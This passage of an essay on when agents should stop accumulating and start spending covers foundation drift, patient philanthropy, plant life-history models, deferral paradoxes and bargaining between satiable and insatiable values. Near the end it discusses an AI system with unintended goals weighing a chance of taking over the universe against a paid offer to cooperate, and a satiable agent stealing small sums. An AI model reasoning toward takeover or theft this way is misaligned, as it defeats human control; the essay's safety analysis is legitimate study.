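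Christiano's explanation was that a foundation's values gradually move towards those of the people it can hire. The Ford case fits this if the professionals available to run a large foundation were more liberal than the family that funded it. A writer in Philanthropy Daily finds that donors' wishes are most often disregarded when liberals take over foundations that conservatives started. But these examples were selected by people with a side in the argument. Contributors to The Chronicle of Philanthropy with 60 years of experience between them doubt that old foundations naturally drift, though they concede that no research settles the matter.

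The best quantitative evidence points to a slightly different cause. *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead* (2021), by the legal scholar Brian Galle, combines data on donors with foundations' tax returns and finds that the ratio of administrative expenses to grants rises by about 12 per cent as soon as a foundation's last living donor dies. A foundation that had spent 10 cents on administration for every dollar it gave away would then spend about 11.2 cents.

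New staff would change a foundation slowly, as old employees retired. A sudden jump suggests that the managers already had somewhat different priorities and the donor had been restraining them. So Christiano seems right that employees' preferences matter, but they may matter little while somebody who cares about the original purpose is watching. Galle's measure also concerns administrative spending, which a foundation could keep low while funding causes its founder would have hated.

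Franklin's funds suggest another limit to the explanation. Their managers had never met him, and some probably cared little for his aims, yet both cities kept part of the money invested until the date he had set. The managers could follow a rule about dates without sharing his values, and a court could enforce it. A rule to promote the public welfare depends far more on the opinions of whoever applies it.

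Precise rules can also defeat a founder's purpose. Trammell mentions ScotsCare, a charity founded centuries ago to help poor Scots in London. There may now be too few poor Scots in London for the charity to spend all its money on. Nobody knows whether its founder cared about Scots in particular or simply saw their poverty as the most pressing problem of the time. If the founder wanted to address the most pressing problem, managers who follow the instructions exactly are failing to do that.

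One way to avoid the problem is to spend the money before the people change. A Philanthropy Daily article recommends that donors spend it within 25 years of their deaths, and cites the Olin Foundation, a conservative funder whose endowment peaked at $118 million. The foundation gave away 18 to 20 per cent of its endowment each year, as much as one four or five times its size might normally give. This made its founder's purpose safer, but he gave up any chance of a much larger sum later.

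### Estimates of how often funds fail

Trammell took what he called a cursory look at institutions from the past thousand years. He estimated that those with clear values and an explicit aim of lasting a long time had lost their money or their purpose at a combined rate of about 0.5 per cent a year, which implies an average life of 200 years. He called the figure very tentative. He left out family trusts, which he thought had done badly, because a large charitable foundation would not resemble one.

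About 4 per cent of American non-profit organisations close each year, though many of them depend on constant fundraising and have no large endowment. Surveys of the effective altruism movement, which encourages giving wherever it does most good, suggest that about 10 per cent of committed individuals drop out each year. Outright confiscation is rarer. Revolutions wiped out two of 23 major national stock markets between 1900 and 2018, those of Russia and China, an average of about 0.07 per cent of markets a year.

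Small differences in these rates matter a great deal over 200 years. Suppose a fund starts with $1 million and earns 5 per cent a year after inflation, but each year has some chance of losing everything to confiscation or a complete change of purpose.

| Chance of total loss each year | Chance of lasting 200 years | Average value to the original purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $17.3 billion |
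| 0.5% | 37% | $6.3 billion |
| 1% | 13% | $2.3 billion |
| 2% | 1.8% | $0.3 billion |

Even at 2 per cent, the average is about 300 times the original sum. But about 98 of every 100 such funds would achieve nothing for their founders, and the other two would have $17.3 billion each. If managers instead diverted 2 per cent of the fund to other purposes each year, every fund would end up with about $300 million.

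Donors with the same aim can improve their odds by setting up several funds. If each of 20 funds faces a separate 1 per cent chance of loss every year, there is a 94 per cent chance that at least one lasts 200 years. If the annual risk is 2 per cent, that chance falls to 30 per cent. As with Finnveden's stored copies of data, this works only if the failures are independent.

A waqf is an Islamic endowment whose founder permanently dedicates property to a stated purpose, often a charitable one. *Financing Kindness as a Society* (2019) reports that waqfs spread across the Islamic world from about the ninth century. Many have since closed, and Branwen takes this as evidence that permanent charities rarely last. Trammell answers that the closures were not independent. If a wave of confiscation that closes every waqf has a 0.5 per cent chance of arriving each year, a waqf has only a 0.7 per cent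 chance of lasting 1,000 years. If one large waqf were split into a billion tiny ones, they would probably all fail in that time, even though the yearly risk was modest.

Branwen replied that a billion failures would still be a valid observation about waqfs, and that correlation affects only confidence in the estimate. He is right that correlation does not lower the risk. But a thousand closures in one conquest are closer to one piece of evidence than to a thousand, so the true rate could be well above or below the observed rate.

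The institutions that people remember are also a biased sample. If 1,000 funds each have a 2 per cent chance of failing every year, about 18 remain after 200 years, and someone who studied only those 18 would find no failures. Trammell's survey probably has some of this bias, since a foundation that collapsed after 20 years leaves fewer records than one that still exists. Branwen points out that Oxford and Cambridge colleges owe their survival to England's unusually long continuity of property rights.

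Uncertainty about the rate can still favour saving. Suppose a donor thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be zero or 2 per cent. The fund then has a 51 per cent chance of lasting 200 years, nearly four times the chance it would have if the risk were certainly 1 per cent. Trammell makes this argument in general terms, and the arithmetic is correct. But it requires the donor to believe that some institution could have a risk close to zero for centuries, which no historical case comes near to proving.

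All these rates come from institutions run by a succession of people, so agents that can copy their goals exactly might do much better. But most of the institutions had no competitor that gained whenever they were cautious, and competition might have raised their losses.

### Patient philanthropy

Trammell's estimate comes from work on patient philanthropy, which means investing charitable money for a long time to do more good with it later. Patient philanthropy is the closest thing today to a deliberate attempt at deferral. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, Trammell (2021) modeled funders who support the same cause and found that the patient ones often spend nothing for a substantial time and invest all their money instead.

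The Founders Pledge report of 2020 compared giving $1 million at once with investing it for ten years. It estimated a 70 per cent chance that investing would do more good, and nine times as much good on average, with very wide uncertainty. Most of the estimated gain came from the possibility that donors would learn about better opportunities. The risks of losing the money or its purpose mattered least of the model's three factors, and the report judged that a well-designed fund could mostly avoid them.

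It is easier to believe that better opportunities will make up for the losses from waiting over ten years than over 200. A yearly loss of 2 per cent removes about 18 per cent of a fund's expected value in ten years, which a modest improvement in opportunities could outweigh. Over 200 years it removes 98 per cent.

Founders Pledge started its Patient Philanthropy Fund in 2021. After three years the fund held about $2.6 million, invested in a global share index, according to Founders Pledge's *What the Patient Philanthropy Fund has achieved in its first three years* (2024). A gift could be multiplied by 750,000, according to the article, which is what a return of 7 per cent a year would produce over 200 years. At 4 per cent, close to what Boston's fund earned before inflation in its second century, the multiple would be about 2,550.

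The law limits how much a foundation can save for later. American private foundations have had to pay out a minimum share of their assets each year since 1969, and that minimum has been 5 per cent since 1976, according to the MacArthur Foundation. A foundation that earns 5 per cent after inflation therefore cannot grow in real terms without new gifts. Congress introduced the rule in response to abuses by foundations, so it is an example of a majority deciding that private savers should not wait indefinitely. In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Bouchard (2025) reports the philosopher David Thorstad's point that the law in most Western democracies hinders plans to save for the distant future.

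Bouchard also questions whether waiting serves the people a donor wants to help. If a donor gave $10 billion to poor people now, they could invest it themselves at the same 7 per cent and have about $8.7 trillion in 100 years. If they would rather spend it, a donor who waits overrides their choice. Founders Pledge sees other people's impatience as an opportunity, because those who care less about the future will sell influence over it at a low price. This answers Bouchard only if the donor's purpose includes helping people not yet born, who cannot choose for themselves.

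Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* discusses protecting a fund's purpose over a long period of saving by handing control irrevocably to an independent foundation with a binding constitution. The Patient Philanthropy Fund has a five-person committee and makes a small grant every year, worth between 0.1 and 1 per cent of its assets, partly to keep its grant-making process working. Its first three grants totalled $6,600. The fund plans to make large grants only for an extraordinary need or opportunity, and its managers did not find one in those three years.

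## Deciding when to stop growing and start spending

The managers of the Patient Philanthropy Fund can wait as long as they like for a great opportunity, but an annual plant dies at the end of the season and leaves only the seed it has made by then. Life-history theory, the study of how organisms divide their resources between growth and reproduction, includes a simple calculation of when the plant should stop growing. An agent that defers its spending faces much the same choice, though it may not know how much time it has.

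### A season with a known end

The biologist Dan Cohen analysed the plant's choice in 1971, and Stephen Macevicz and George Oster extended the analysis to insect colonies in 1976. In the simplest version, each unit of a plant's body produces r units of new material a day until the season ends on day T. The new material can become either seed or more body, but only body produces more material.

Consider one unit of new material on day t. If it becomes seed, the plant gains one unit of seed. If it becomes body, it can produce r units of seed a day for the rest of the season, or r(T − t) in total. Growth is therefore better as long as r(T − t) is above 1, and seed is better afterwards. The plant should put everything into growth until day

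T − 1/r

and everything into seed from then on. It gains nothing by splitting its output, because on any given day the better use is the same for every unit.

A plant that starts with one unit of body and switches from growth to seed production on day s of a T-day season makes r(T − s)exp(rs) units of seed. The results below are for r = 0.1 and a 100-day season.

| Plan | Units of seed |
|---|---|
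| Split output evenly throughout | 147 |
| Switch on day 50 | 740 |
| Switch on day 80 | 5,960 |
| Switch on day 90 | 8,100 |
| Switch on day 95 | 6,680 |
| Switch on day 99 | 1,990 |
| Never switch | 0 |

A plant that switches ten days too early still makes almost three-quarters of the maximum, while one that switches ten days too late makes nothing.

Growth rates usually change over a season. Johansson and Bolmgren (2019), in *Is timing of reproduction according to temperature sums an optimal strategy?*, explain that the best day to switch is then the one on which the growth rates for all the remaining days add up to 1. A plant cannot detect these rates in advance, so it has to rely on a cue, such as the warmth it has accumulated since spring. Johansson and Bolmgren show that this cue works perfectly if every year brings the same total warmth, but otherwise shifts the switch in the wrong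 direction. In an unusually productive year the plant should switch later, but it reaches its quota of warmth sooner and so switches earlier.

An agent that plans to spend once it reaches a certain size would make the same mistake. Suppose the plant in the table always switches at the size it normally reaches on day 90. If r rises to 0.11 for one season, it reaches that size on day 82 and makes 16,200 units of seed. It could have made 22,000 by switching on day 91, which is now the best day. A plant that always switches on day 90 makes 21,900. A fixed date is therefore better than a fixed size when growth is unpredictable but the end of the season is predictable.

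Losses also change the best day. Silva, Hansson and Johansson (2024), in *Phenological evolution in annual plants under light competition*, give a general formula that covers them. If the body dies off at a rate m while finished seed is safe, the plant should switch

−ln(1 − m/r)/m

days before the end. With r at 0.1 and m at 0.05, this is about 14 days, so the plant should switch on day 86. The same formula applies if m is the daily chance that the whole plant dies. Growth is never worthwhile once m reaches r, because the body then loses at least as much as it can add.

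If the plant loses 5 per cent of its seed a day but none of its body, it should wait until about day 92. If it loses body and seed at the same rate, the two effects cancel and day 90 is best again. A family saving for a cathedral should likewise consider whether a danger threatens the money, the building or both. The risk of theft is a reason to build sooner, because a thief could take the money but not the building. The risk of a war that would destroy both equally is no reason to hurry if the family knows the date by which it must finish.

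An agent that could instantly sell everything at full value should keep growing until the last day. An investor can sell shares, but specialised factories are hard to convert, and a plant cannot turn its leaves into seed. An agent whose wealth is hard to convert has to switch to spending earlier.

### How well plants, bees and salmon fit

Annual plants fit the model fairly well. According to Silva and colleagues, measurements by the biologists King and Roughgarden show plants producing nearly as much seed as possible. But the model predicts an instant switch, and in at least some species the switch typically takes a few weeks.

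Social insects are a harder test. Many wasp and bee colonies last a single season. Their workers correspond to the plant's body, and their new queens and males to its seed. Under the model, a colony should raise only workers and then switch abruptly to raising only queens and males, but many species switch gradually. Mitesser, Weissel and colleagues (2007), in *Adaptive dynamic resource allocation in annual eusocial insects*, examined daily records of five colonies of the bee *Lasioglossum malachurum* near Würzburg, Germany. These colonies raised workers alongside queens and males for about 11 days, in a season with about 50 days of foraging.

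Biologists had usually explained such overlaps as a hedge against seasons of uncertain length. Mitesser and colleagues tested this by calculating the best schedule. They estimated from weather records and flowering dates that season length typically varies by about 5 days. For that much variation, their model predicts either an abrupt switch or an overlap of less than 5 days, depending on how the variation is distributed. Hedging therefore accounts for less than half of the observed overlap.

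Uncertainty mainly moves the switch earlier. Suppose the season in the plant example is equally likely to last 90 or 110 days. A plant that switches on day 100 makes 22,000 units of seed in a long season and none in a short one, and its average of 11,000 is the highest any single switching day gives. But if every plant in the lineage does this and faces the same weather, the first short season ends the lineage. The lineage grows fastest in the long run if its plants switch on about day 84, which gives about 2,700 units in a short season and 11,400 in a long one.

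As with risky successors, agents that share a goal can take more risk by switching late from growing to spending if their deadlines are independent. An agent that is alone in wanting something has more reason to switch early.

A mixed schedule can be the best hedge if the length of the season varies enormously. In some cases Mitesser and colleagues calculated, the colony should first raise a burst of queens and males, then go partly back to raising workers, and finish with queens and males alone. An agent with little idea when its contest will end could similarly spend a little early to secure part of what it wants, then return to growth.

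Pacific salmon come closest to an all-or-nothing strategy. They do most of their growing at sea, stop feeding on the way up their home river, breed once and die. Unlike annual plants, though, they don't all face the same deadline. Fish of the same species return at different ages, and some males come back early while still small. The difficulty of the journey may explain their behaviour better than a deadline does, since a fish that is unlikely to survive a second journey has little reason to save energy for one. Atlantic salmon, which sometimes survive to breed again, keep more energy in reserve.

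### Why many organisms mix growth and reproduction

*Quantifying and understanding reproductive allocation schedules in plants* traces the all-or-nothing result to models in which energy turns into growth or offspring at a constant rate. In these models, a single bout of reproduction is always best. But if a plant makes so many seeds that they compete with one another for space, the thousandth seed adds less than the first. According to *Twelve fundamental life histories evolving through allocation‐dependent fecundity and survival*, such diminishing returns favour a gradual increase in reproduction with age.

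The danger of reproducing can have the opposite effect. If even a little reproduction is dangerous and further reproduction adds little danger, a long-lived plant may do best to reproduce heavily in some years and not at all in others. An agent that would reveal its plans to its rivals by spending anything at all has a similar reason to spend a lot at once rather than in small amounts.

Growth and reproduction may also depend on each other. *Annual Plant Life Histories and the Paradigm of Resource Allocation* (1992) argues that the all-or-nothing prediction follows from treating them as independent. A stalk that carries leaves and flowers contributes to both growth and reproduction. Similarly, a university that wants knowledge for its own sake may also earn money from its discoveries, so it does not have to choose between spending and growing.

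Plants that live for many years have to save resources as well as reproduce. The model tested in *Testing a General Theory for Optimal Flowering Time in Deciduous Perennial Plants* divides each year into three phases. The plant regrows its leaves partly from last year's reserves, then relies on what the leaves produce, and finally divides its output between reproduction and reserves for next year. An agent that expects to compete again has the same reason to keep some resources in reserve.

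Mitesser and colleagues suggest other explanations for their bees' behaviour. Each worker may be less productive in a large colony, or the queen may be unable to lay eggs fast enough for an abrupt switch. Some workers may leave to breed for themselves, even if this makes the colony less successful. An organisation has a similar problem if its staff and founders gain from spending at different times.

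### Rivals who keep growing

The best day to switch can also depend on a plant's neighbours, because a plant that stops growing while they continue will soon be in their shade. Silva and colleagues looked for an evolutionarily stable flowering time, meaning that if every plant adopts it, a rare plant that flowers at any other time does worse. In their model with standard settings, plants should grow for the first 67 per cent of the season if there is no competition for light, and for about 83 per cent if there is.

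Each plant then ends up with about 18 per cent less seed than if all of them had switched at the earlier time, but no plant can gain by switching earlier on its own. Agents who compete for resources before a known deadline may similarly keep growing longer than any of them would like. They could avoid this by agreeing on an earlier date, as long as all of them want to spend and can check that the others have stopped growing.

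### The turnpike theorem

Economists found a similar pattern in plans for whole economies. In *Linear Programming and Economic Analysis* (1958), Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow considered a planner who wants an economy to end a long period with particular goods in particular proportions. The economy uses goods to make more goods, and one mix of them allows all of them to grow together at the fastest steady rate.

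According to their turnpike theorem, if the period is long enough, the best plan is to move towards this mix, stay close to it most of the time, and leave it near the end to produce what the planner wants. They compared this to a long drive, on which it is worth making a detour to reach a turnpike (a fast American toll road).

Suppose the best mix grows by 10 per cent a year, and any noticeably different mix by at most 8 per cent. Suppose also that adopting the best mix at the start and leaving it at the end costs half of the final total. A plan that spends N years away from the best mix produces at most

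(1.08/1.10)ᴺ

of what uninterrupted growth at 10 per cent would produce. This falls below half when N reaches 38, so a plan that spends 38 years or more away from the best mix loses to one that pays for the detour. The limit is the same whether the whole period lasts 100 years or 10,000. The economist Roy Radner used this kind of reasoning to prove a version of the theorem in 1961.

A planner who wants cathedrals and one who wants warships would therefore run nearly identical economies for more than 99 per cent of a 10,000-year period. This supports Christiano's claim that agents with different final values can compete in the same way. Even if converting the economy used up 99 per cent of the final total, the limit would rise only to about 250 years.

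The theorem assumes that the planner knows the final date, has fixed technology, and cares only about what exists at the end. Someone who also wants leisure or honest government along the way may have to accept slower growth throughout. Leaving the turnpike while rivals stay on it is also dangerous. In the example, a rival that never converts its economy could end up twice as large, which matters a great deal if the contest continues past the final date.

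### When there is no last day

The calculations so far count back from a final date. Without one, an agent may never find a reason to stop growing. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes a puzzle that the philosopher John Pollock published in 1983 about EverBetter Wine, which improves forever. Whenever its owner opens the bottle, waiting another day would have been better, but an owner who always waits never drinks the wine.

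Landesman's *When to Terminate a Charitable Trust?* (1995) raises the same problem for altruists who want to do as much good as possible. They may have an endless series of better options and no best one. *The Philanthropist's Paradox* describes a donor who thinks happiness matters equally whenever it occurs. If invested money will always do more good later, this donor should always keep investing. Once a fund has grown to $17.3 billion at 5 per cent a year, waiting one more year adds another $865 million, and the argument for waiting is as strong as it was in the first year.

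Economists met this problem when they tried to plan for future generations without valuing them less than the present one. *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model* (Shiell, 2005) explains what Tjalling Koopmans called "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". A planner can build up capital and later spend some of it on a splurge, a burst of extra consumption. If the population grows by 2 per cent a year, a splurge of the same size per person benefits twice as many people after 35 years, and four times as many after 70. A planner who counts everyone equally therefore always gains by postponing it. In the limit, the economy saves everything and nobody enjoys the splurge.

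Counting people equally in a growing population has the same effect as giving each later year more weight. Koopmans, in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, found that his model had a best plan only if the discount rate on the average person's welfare was zero or higher. The planner in the example in effect uses a rate of minus 2 per cent.

Shiell's solution is to rule out any plan under which consumption per person ever falls. Consumption has to fall after a splurge, so the rule excludes splurges and removes the reason to save for one. The best remaining plan raises consumption gradually towards the highest level that people can sustain for ever. But it requires later generations to consume less than they could, and Shiell acknowledges that under this rule more is not always better. People who believe in fairness between generations might accept that, but the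 rule would not help someone whose purpose is to build one enormous cathedral.

The puzzle is less serious if the benefits of waiting level off. Suppose the wine's quality after n years is n/(n + 1) of some upper limit. After 99 years it has reached 99 per cent, so its owner can't lose much by opening it then. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) make this point about someone who may choose any finite lifespan. If the value of a longer life levels off, a very large number of years is a good choice. If it grows without limit, they think one can only rank the options, with two years better than one, three better than two, and so on.

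They also describe a man in Purgatory who can earn two days in Heaven by first spending a day in Hell. He accepts, but every evening, before he can collect, he gets the same offer and accepts again, so he spends eternity in Hell. Each deal would have been good by itself, but he judged each one without considering which later deals he would accept. Waiting carries the same risk. A year of waiting is worthwhile only if the agent will eventually spend what it gains, so an agent that expects to always find another reason to wait should not count on those gains.

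In another of their examples, Eve may eat any finite number of pieces of an apple, but will lose her place in Eden if she eats infinitely many. Whatever she does with the other pieces, eating one more makes her better off. If she can bind herself to stop after some large number of pieces, such as a million, she should. If she can't, and believes that her present choice won't influence her later ones, Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she will rationally eat every piece. They regard her loss of Eden as a penalty for being unable to bind herself, not for being irrational. The binding has to be extremely reliable, because even a one-in-ten-million chance of weakening at each later piece would add up to infinitely many lapses.

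A deferring agent is better off than Eve because it only has to stop waiting once. If it has an independent 0.1 per cent chance each year of losing patience and spending everything, it will almost certainly spend eventually, after 1,000 years on average. This would be a poor way to choose a date, but better than waiting for ever.

### What can fix a date

Physics limits which galaxies Shulman's settlers can reach, so they can start creating happy lives after they reach the last one. Most agents have no such clear limit to their growth, but changes in returns or risks can also give them a reason to stop.

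For an agent to grow for a while and then start spending, its rate of return must fall or its risk of loss must rise until the two are equal. Suppose instead that both are constant, and that the agent can spend all its wealth at once. If it earns 5 per cent a year and has a 2 per cent annual chance of losing everything, its expected wealth grows by about 3 per cent a year, so waiting is always better. If the risk were 6 per cent, it should spend immediately.

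Suppose the risk stays at 2 per cent while the return starts at 5 per cent and falls by 0.02 percentage points each year. The return equals the risk after 150 years, which is the best time to spend. The agent's expected wealth, after accounting for the risk, is then about 9.5 times the original amount. If it waits another 150 years, its expected wealth falls back to the original amount. An agent that judged by its first century of returns might miss the right moment.

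In the colonization race that Hanson describes, a colony launches its seeds only once its own growth slows, and a seed keeps travelling until it becomes more likely to fail with each additional light-year. Colonists at the edge of a galaxy stay longer at each stop because they need to save for the emptier space ahead. Slowing growth can therefore be a reason to change investments, and an agent should check for better ones elsewhere before it decides to start spending.

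Rising danger is a reason to spend sooner, and perhaps faster. A comment under Shulman's post on Reflective Disequilibrium suggests that the need for defence could disrupt plans to draw a star system's energy slowly over trillions of years, but that the owners could still use it up quickly. If Sandberg is right that resources could be vastly more valuable in the very distant future, using the energy quickly would be an enormous sacrifice.

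When neither returns nor risks provide a date, an agent can choose one and bind itself to it, as Franklin did with his 100 and 200 years. If waiting is always better, no calculation can show that 200 years is better than 201, but any date on which the agent will spend is better than none. The date can also depend on a condition. For example, a trust could require its trustees to spend once their expected return, minus the risk of loss, has stayed below 1 per cent for ten years. Such a rule allows for changing circumstances but gives trustees who enjoy managing a fortune more room to argue that the condition has not been met.

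Another possibility is to spend a fixed fraction of wealth each year. An agent that spends 1 per cent annually avoids endless deferral because it never has to decide when to begin, and its spending can grow for ever. But the spending slows the agent's growth every year, so in a contest that lasts for thousands of years it loses most of the benefit of deferral.

### Where the comparison with plants breaks down

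Biologists have good reason to expect plants to switch at roughly the right time. *Mathematical modeling for developmental processes* explains that the plants that leave the most offspring outcompete the others, so after many generations the survivors should be close to the optimum. In the example above, a plant that switches on day 99 leaves only a quarter as much seed as one that switches on day 90, and a plant that never switches leaves none.

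Selection does not correct an agent's mistakes about final values in this way. An agent that wants cathedrals and never builds one has failed completely by its own standards, but it still has all its wealth. The timing of a plant's switch from growth to seeds affects how much it multiplies, since this year's seeds are next year's plants. Building a cathedral does not reliably produce more agents who want cathedrals, so selection would tend to eliminate agents that spend their wealth this way.

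Competition may even favour agents who wait too long. Suppose many agents start equally large and grow by 5 per cent a year, and each year 1 per cent of those still growing decide to stop. After 100 years, 63 per cent of the agents have stopped, but together they hold only about a fifth of all resources, even if they have not yet spent anything. If agents pass on their tendency to stop early or late, those that stop late will hold a growing share.

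This selection weakens if opportunities for growth run out, because an agent then gains little by waiting. Hanson's colonists face only weak selection against settling far behind the edge of the race, but he thinks their behaviour there could be somewhat arbitrary, because it depends on hard-to-predict details of how their tendencies are encoded. So an agent's purpose might survive until the end of the race, but that would depend on the agent's own precautions, including those against coming to value growth for its own sake, because competition would do nothing to preserve it.

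The law can make endless deferral easier or harder. American foundations pay little or no tax on their earnings. *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead* points out that this subsidy is worth more the longer they leave their money unspent, and concludes that the law strongly encourages them to save, even when current needs are great. The minimum payout makes deferral harder, and courts stopped Holdeen's trusts from saving for 1,000 years.

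An agent can use such pressure by giving someone else a right to the money on a set date. Boston and Philadelphia had good reason to remember when Franklin's funds were due to pay out, because they were entitled to spend much of the money.

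## Sharing resources between values that can be satisfied and values that cannot

Once agents start spending resources, some will soon have enough, such as someone who wants to build only one cathedral. Others, such as someone who wants as many happy people as possible, can always use another galaxy.

A satiable value is one that a limited amount of resources can almost fully satisfy. With an insatiable value, more resources always bring substantially more of what the agent wants. Let x be the share of all resources that an agent holds. A simple formula for how far this share satisfies a satiable value is

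x / (x + k)

where k is the share that leaves the agent half satisfied. If k is one millionth, a share of one ten-thousandth already gives 99 per cent satisfaction, and owning everything else would add less than one percentage point. The simplest insatiable value is linear, meaning that satisfaction rises in proportion to x. A share of one ten-thousandth then gives only 0.01 per cent.

Other values fall in between. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of 1 + x/k, each doubling of a large share adds about the same amount. The agent always wants more, but it cares less about each extra galaxy. With the same k, a ten-thousandth of all resources gives this agent a third of the satisfaction of owning everything.

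### Who ends up with most of the resources

Suppose two agents start with one unit of resources each. The first is 99 per cent satisfied with its unit and stops growing. The second wants as much as possible and grows by 5 per cent a year. After 200 years the second agent holds about 17,300 units, and the first holds less than 0.006 per cent of the total. Measured by share of resources, competition has almost eliminated the first agent's values, but that agent is still 99 per cent satisfied because it still has its unit.

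Competition here favours agents that are hard to satisfy, as it does in a growing market. But this matters much less to the satiable agent than a growth penalty would to an agent with linear values, whose satisfaction falls in proportion to its share.

A similar shift can happen within one person. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill point out that people usually want some things with quickly diminishing returns, such as comforts for themselves, and others whose returns diminish more slowly. As they get richer, they should spend a growing share of their money on the second kind. This could favour altruism, but Moorhouse and MacAskill don't count on it, because somebody might want ever more blissful copies of themselves, or galaxies as collector's items, or more enormous works of art than a rival has. They estimate that billionaires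 own about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year. At a 5 per cent return, their wealth would yield $800 billion a year, so they give away only 6 per cent of the yield, though today's billionaires are far poorer than anyone who owned a galaxy would be.

### How little it takes to satisfy some values

Bostrom and two colleagues discuss what they call "resource-satiable" values. They calculate that if the world economy became 50 to 75 times larger, 5 per cent of its output could give everyone alive $40,000 a year. They also imagine a planner who cares mostly about giving people cheap meat and only slightly about animals. This planner allows factory farming in a poor society, but in a rich enough one the slight concern for animals is enough to make the planner discourage it. A planner with no such concern would never discourage it. So in a very rich world, it may matter little whether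 the powerful give away 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent, as long as they give something. Bostrom and his colleagues call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the letter mathematicians use for a tiny quantity.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom apply the idea to a conflict between humans and digital minds that can get far more well-being out of the same resources. Someone who wants the greatest total well-being would give these minds everything, and many humans would prefer to give them nothing. If the digital minds get 99.99 per cent of the resources and humans get 0.01 per cent, the person who wants the greatest total well-being gets 99.99 per cent of what they want. Shulman and Bostrom think ordinary humans might regard this split as at least 90 per cent as good as having everything, because there would be so many more resources than today. They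 recommend making both extremes less likely in exchange for a better chance of the compromise.

### Bargaining over one unit

The share that the satiable side would get is less obvious. John Nash proposed that two bargaining parties choose the division that maximises the product of their gains, where each party's gain is its utility under the agreement minus its utility without one.

Suppose two agents are dividing one unit and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The first agent's utility equals its share, and the second's is the square root of its share. If the second agent gets x, the product is

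(1 − x)√x

A small increase in x lowers the first factor at a proportional rate of 1/(1 − x) and raises the second at a rate of 1/(2x). These rates are equal when 1 − x = 2x, so the second agent gets a third. Two linear agents would each get half.

Diminishing returns weaken the second agent's bargaining position because it has less to gain by holding out. Suppose the unit is split evenly and each agent considers demanding another hundredth, at some risk that the talks collapse. The extra hundredth would raise the linear agent's utility by 2 per cent, so it would accept a risk of almost 2 per cent. The second agent's utility would rise by only 1 per cent, so it would accept about half that risk. The linear agent can therefore hold out for more than half. When it holds two-thirds, both agents would accept a risk of about 1.5 per cent.

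The table shows the result of Nash's rule when a linear agent is paired with different partners, with k set to one millionth. Satisfaction is relative to owning everything.

| How the partner's satisfaction rises with its share, x | Partner's share | Partner's satisfaction | Linear agent's share and satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| √x | 33% | 58% | 67% |
| ln(1 + x/k) | 8% | 82% | 92% |
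| x/(x + k) | 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The partner in the last row is the weakest bargainer, but it loses the least from being weak because even its tiny share is ten times what it needs to be 99 per cent satisfied.

Nash derived his rule from conditions that he thought a reasonable settlement should meet, and real bargainers may not follow it. The result also depends on what happens if talks fail. If failure leads to a fight in which each side has an even chance of winning everything, the agent with square-root utility gets 37 per cent instead of 33, because it can expect something even without a deal.

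### Why a satiable agent avoids gambling for everything

Diminishing returns also make such a fight unattractive. An agent with square-root utility values an even chance of winning everything the same as a guaranteed quarter. An agent with the satiable value above values that chance the same as a guaranteed share of about one millionth, and values even a 99 per cent chance no more than a guaranteed ten-thousandth. A linear agent with an even chance of victory would need at least half to prefer peace.

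Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes using this difference as a safety measure. If an AI system has unintended goals, values resources linearly and believes it has an even chance of taking over the universe, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to cooperate. Suppose instead that developers had trained it to have the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is its wealth in dollars. It would then prefer a 51 per cent chance of receiving $394 to a 50 per cent chance of owning everything.

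The offer fails if the system is more confident of victory than of payment. An agent can also be too easily satisfied. If its utility levels off even sooner, it will steal $10 if theft is 99 per cent likely to succeed, because it values $394 hardly more than $10 and considers payment less certain. Satiable agents therefore have little reason to gamble for the universe, but they may still take the small amount they need by whatever means is safest.

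Two agents with diminishing returns can gain a lot by agreeing to share before they know who would win. In an example from Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), the United States and China each have an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources while the other is left with 1. If utility is logarithmic, this gamble is worth only as much to each side as a guaranteed 100 units, whereas an even split could give each 5,000. But both sides prefer an even split only if each has a chance of winning between about 8 and 92 per cent. Outside that range, the stronger side will demand more than half.

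A side that later becomes sure of victory also has a reason to break the agreement. The essay suggests that the two sides could grow in step and monitor each other so that neither gains a decisive lead, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited their nuclear weapons. It describes this arrangement as promising but very hard to achieve.

### When a small share is not safe

A linear agent that holds 99.99 per cent of all resources still gains by taking the satiable agent's remaining ten-thousandth if it can do so without losing anything. It would give up little by leaving the satiable agent alone, but it will do so only if it has some small degree of generosity, is bound by an agreement it cannot break, or expects a damaging fight.

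A rival that only wants resources will not use up more than a ten-thousandth of everything to capture a ten-thousandth, so the fight may consume only a small share of the total. But if a billion galaxies are within reach, that share is 100,000 galaxies, and the rival could use up tens of thousands of galaxies in an attack and still gain. The bargain is therefore easiest where defence has enough of an advantage over attack to make conquest wasteful, or where an institution that both sides obey protects property.

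Shulman and Bostrom think it is easier to describe a world in which both sides do well than to keep one side from later overriding the other's interests. One of their suggestions is to create a large majority of digital minds that have good lives and want to preserve the arrangement, including when they design their successors. They compare this with the common view that societies may protect minorities who are expensive to support. But they are unsure whether it is acceptable to engineer minds to consent.

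A satiable agent is also an easy target for threats, including threats that a majority would gain nothing by copying. Take the agent that is 99 per cent satisfied with one ten-thousandth of all resources. If it hands over half of its resources, it is still 98 per cent satisfied, so it would give up that half to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing everything. Each further demand reduces its satisfaction by more than the last, but by then it has surrendered most of its resources. A commitment never to give in might deter such demands, as long as rivals believe it.

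Offering a rival a small share of resources will not help if the rival wants the satiable agent to fail. Suppose one group wants to preserve a planet full of wild animals, and another believes that the animals' suffering makes the planet an atrocity. If the second group objects to the planet as strongly as it would to losing 30 per cent of all resources, the first group cannot win its consent by offering one ten-thousandth of them. Bostrom and his colleagues limit their case for minimal generosity to values that nobody directly opposes and that compete with others solely for resources.

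### Accumulating for safety

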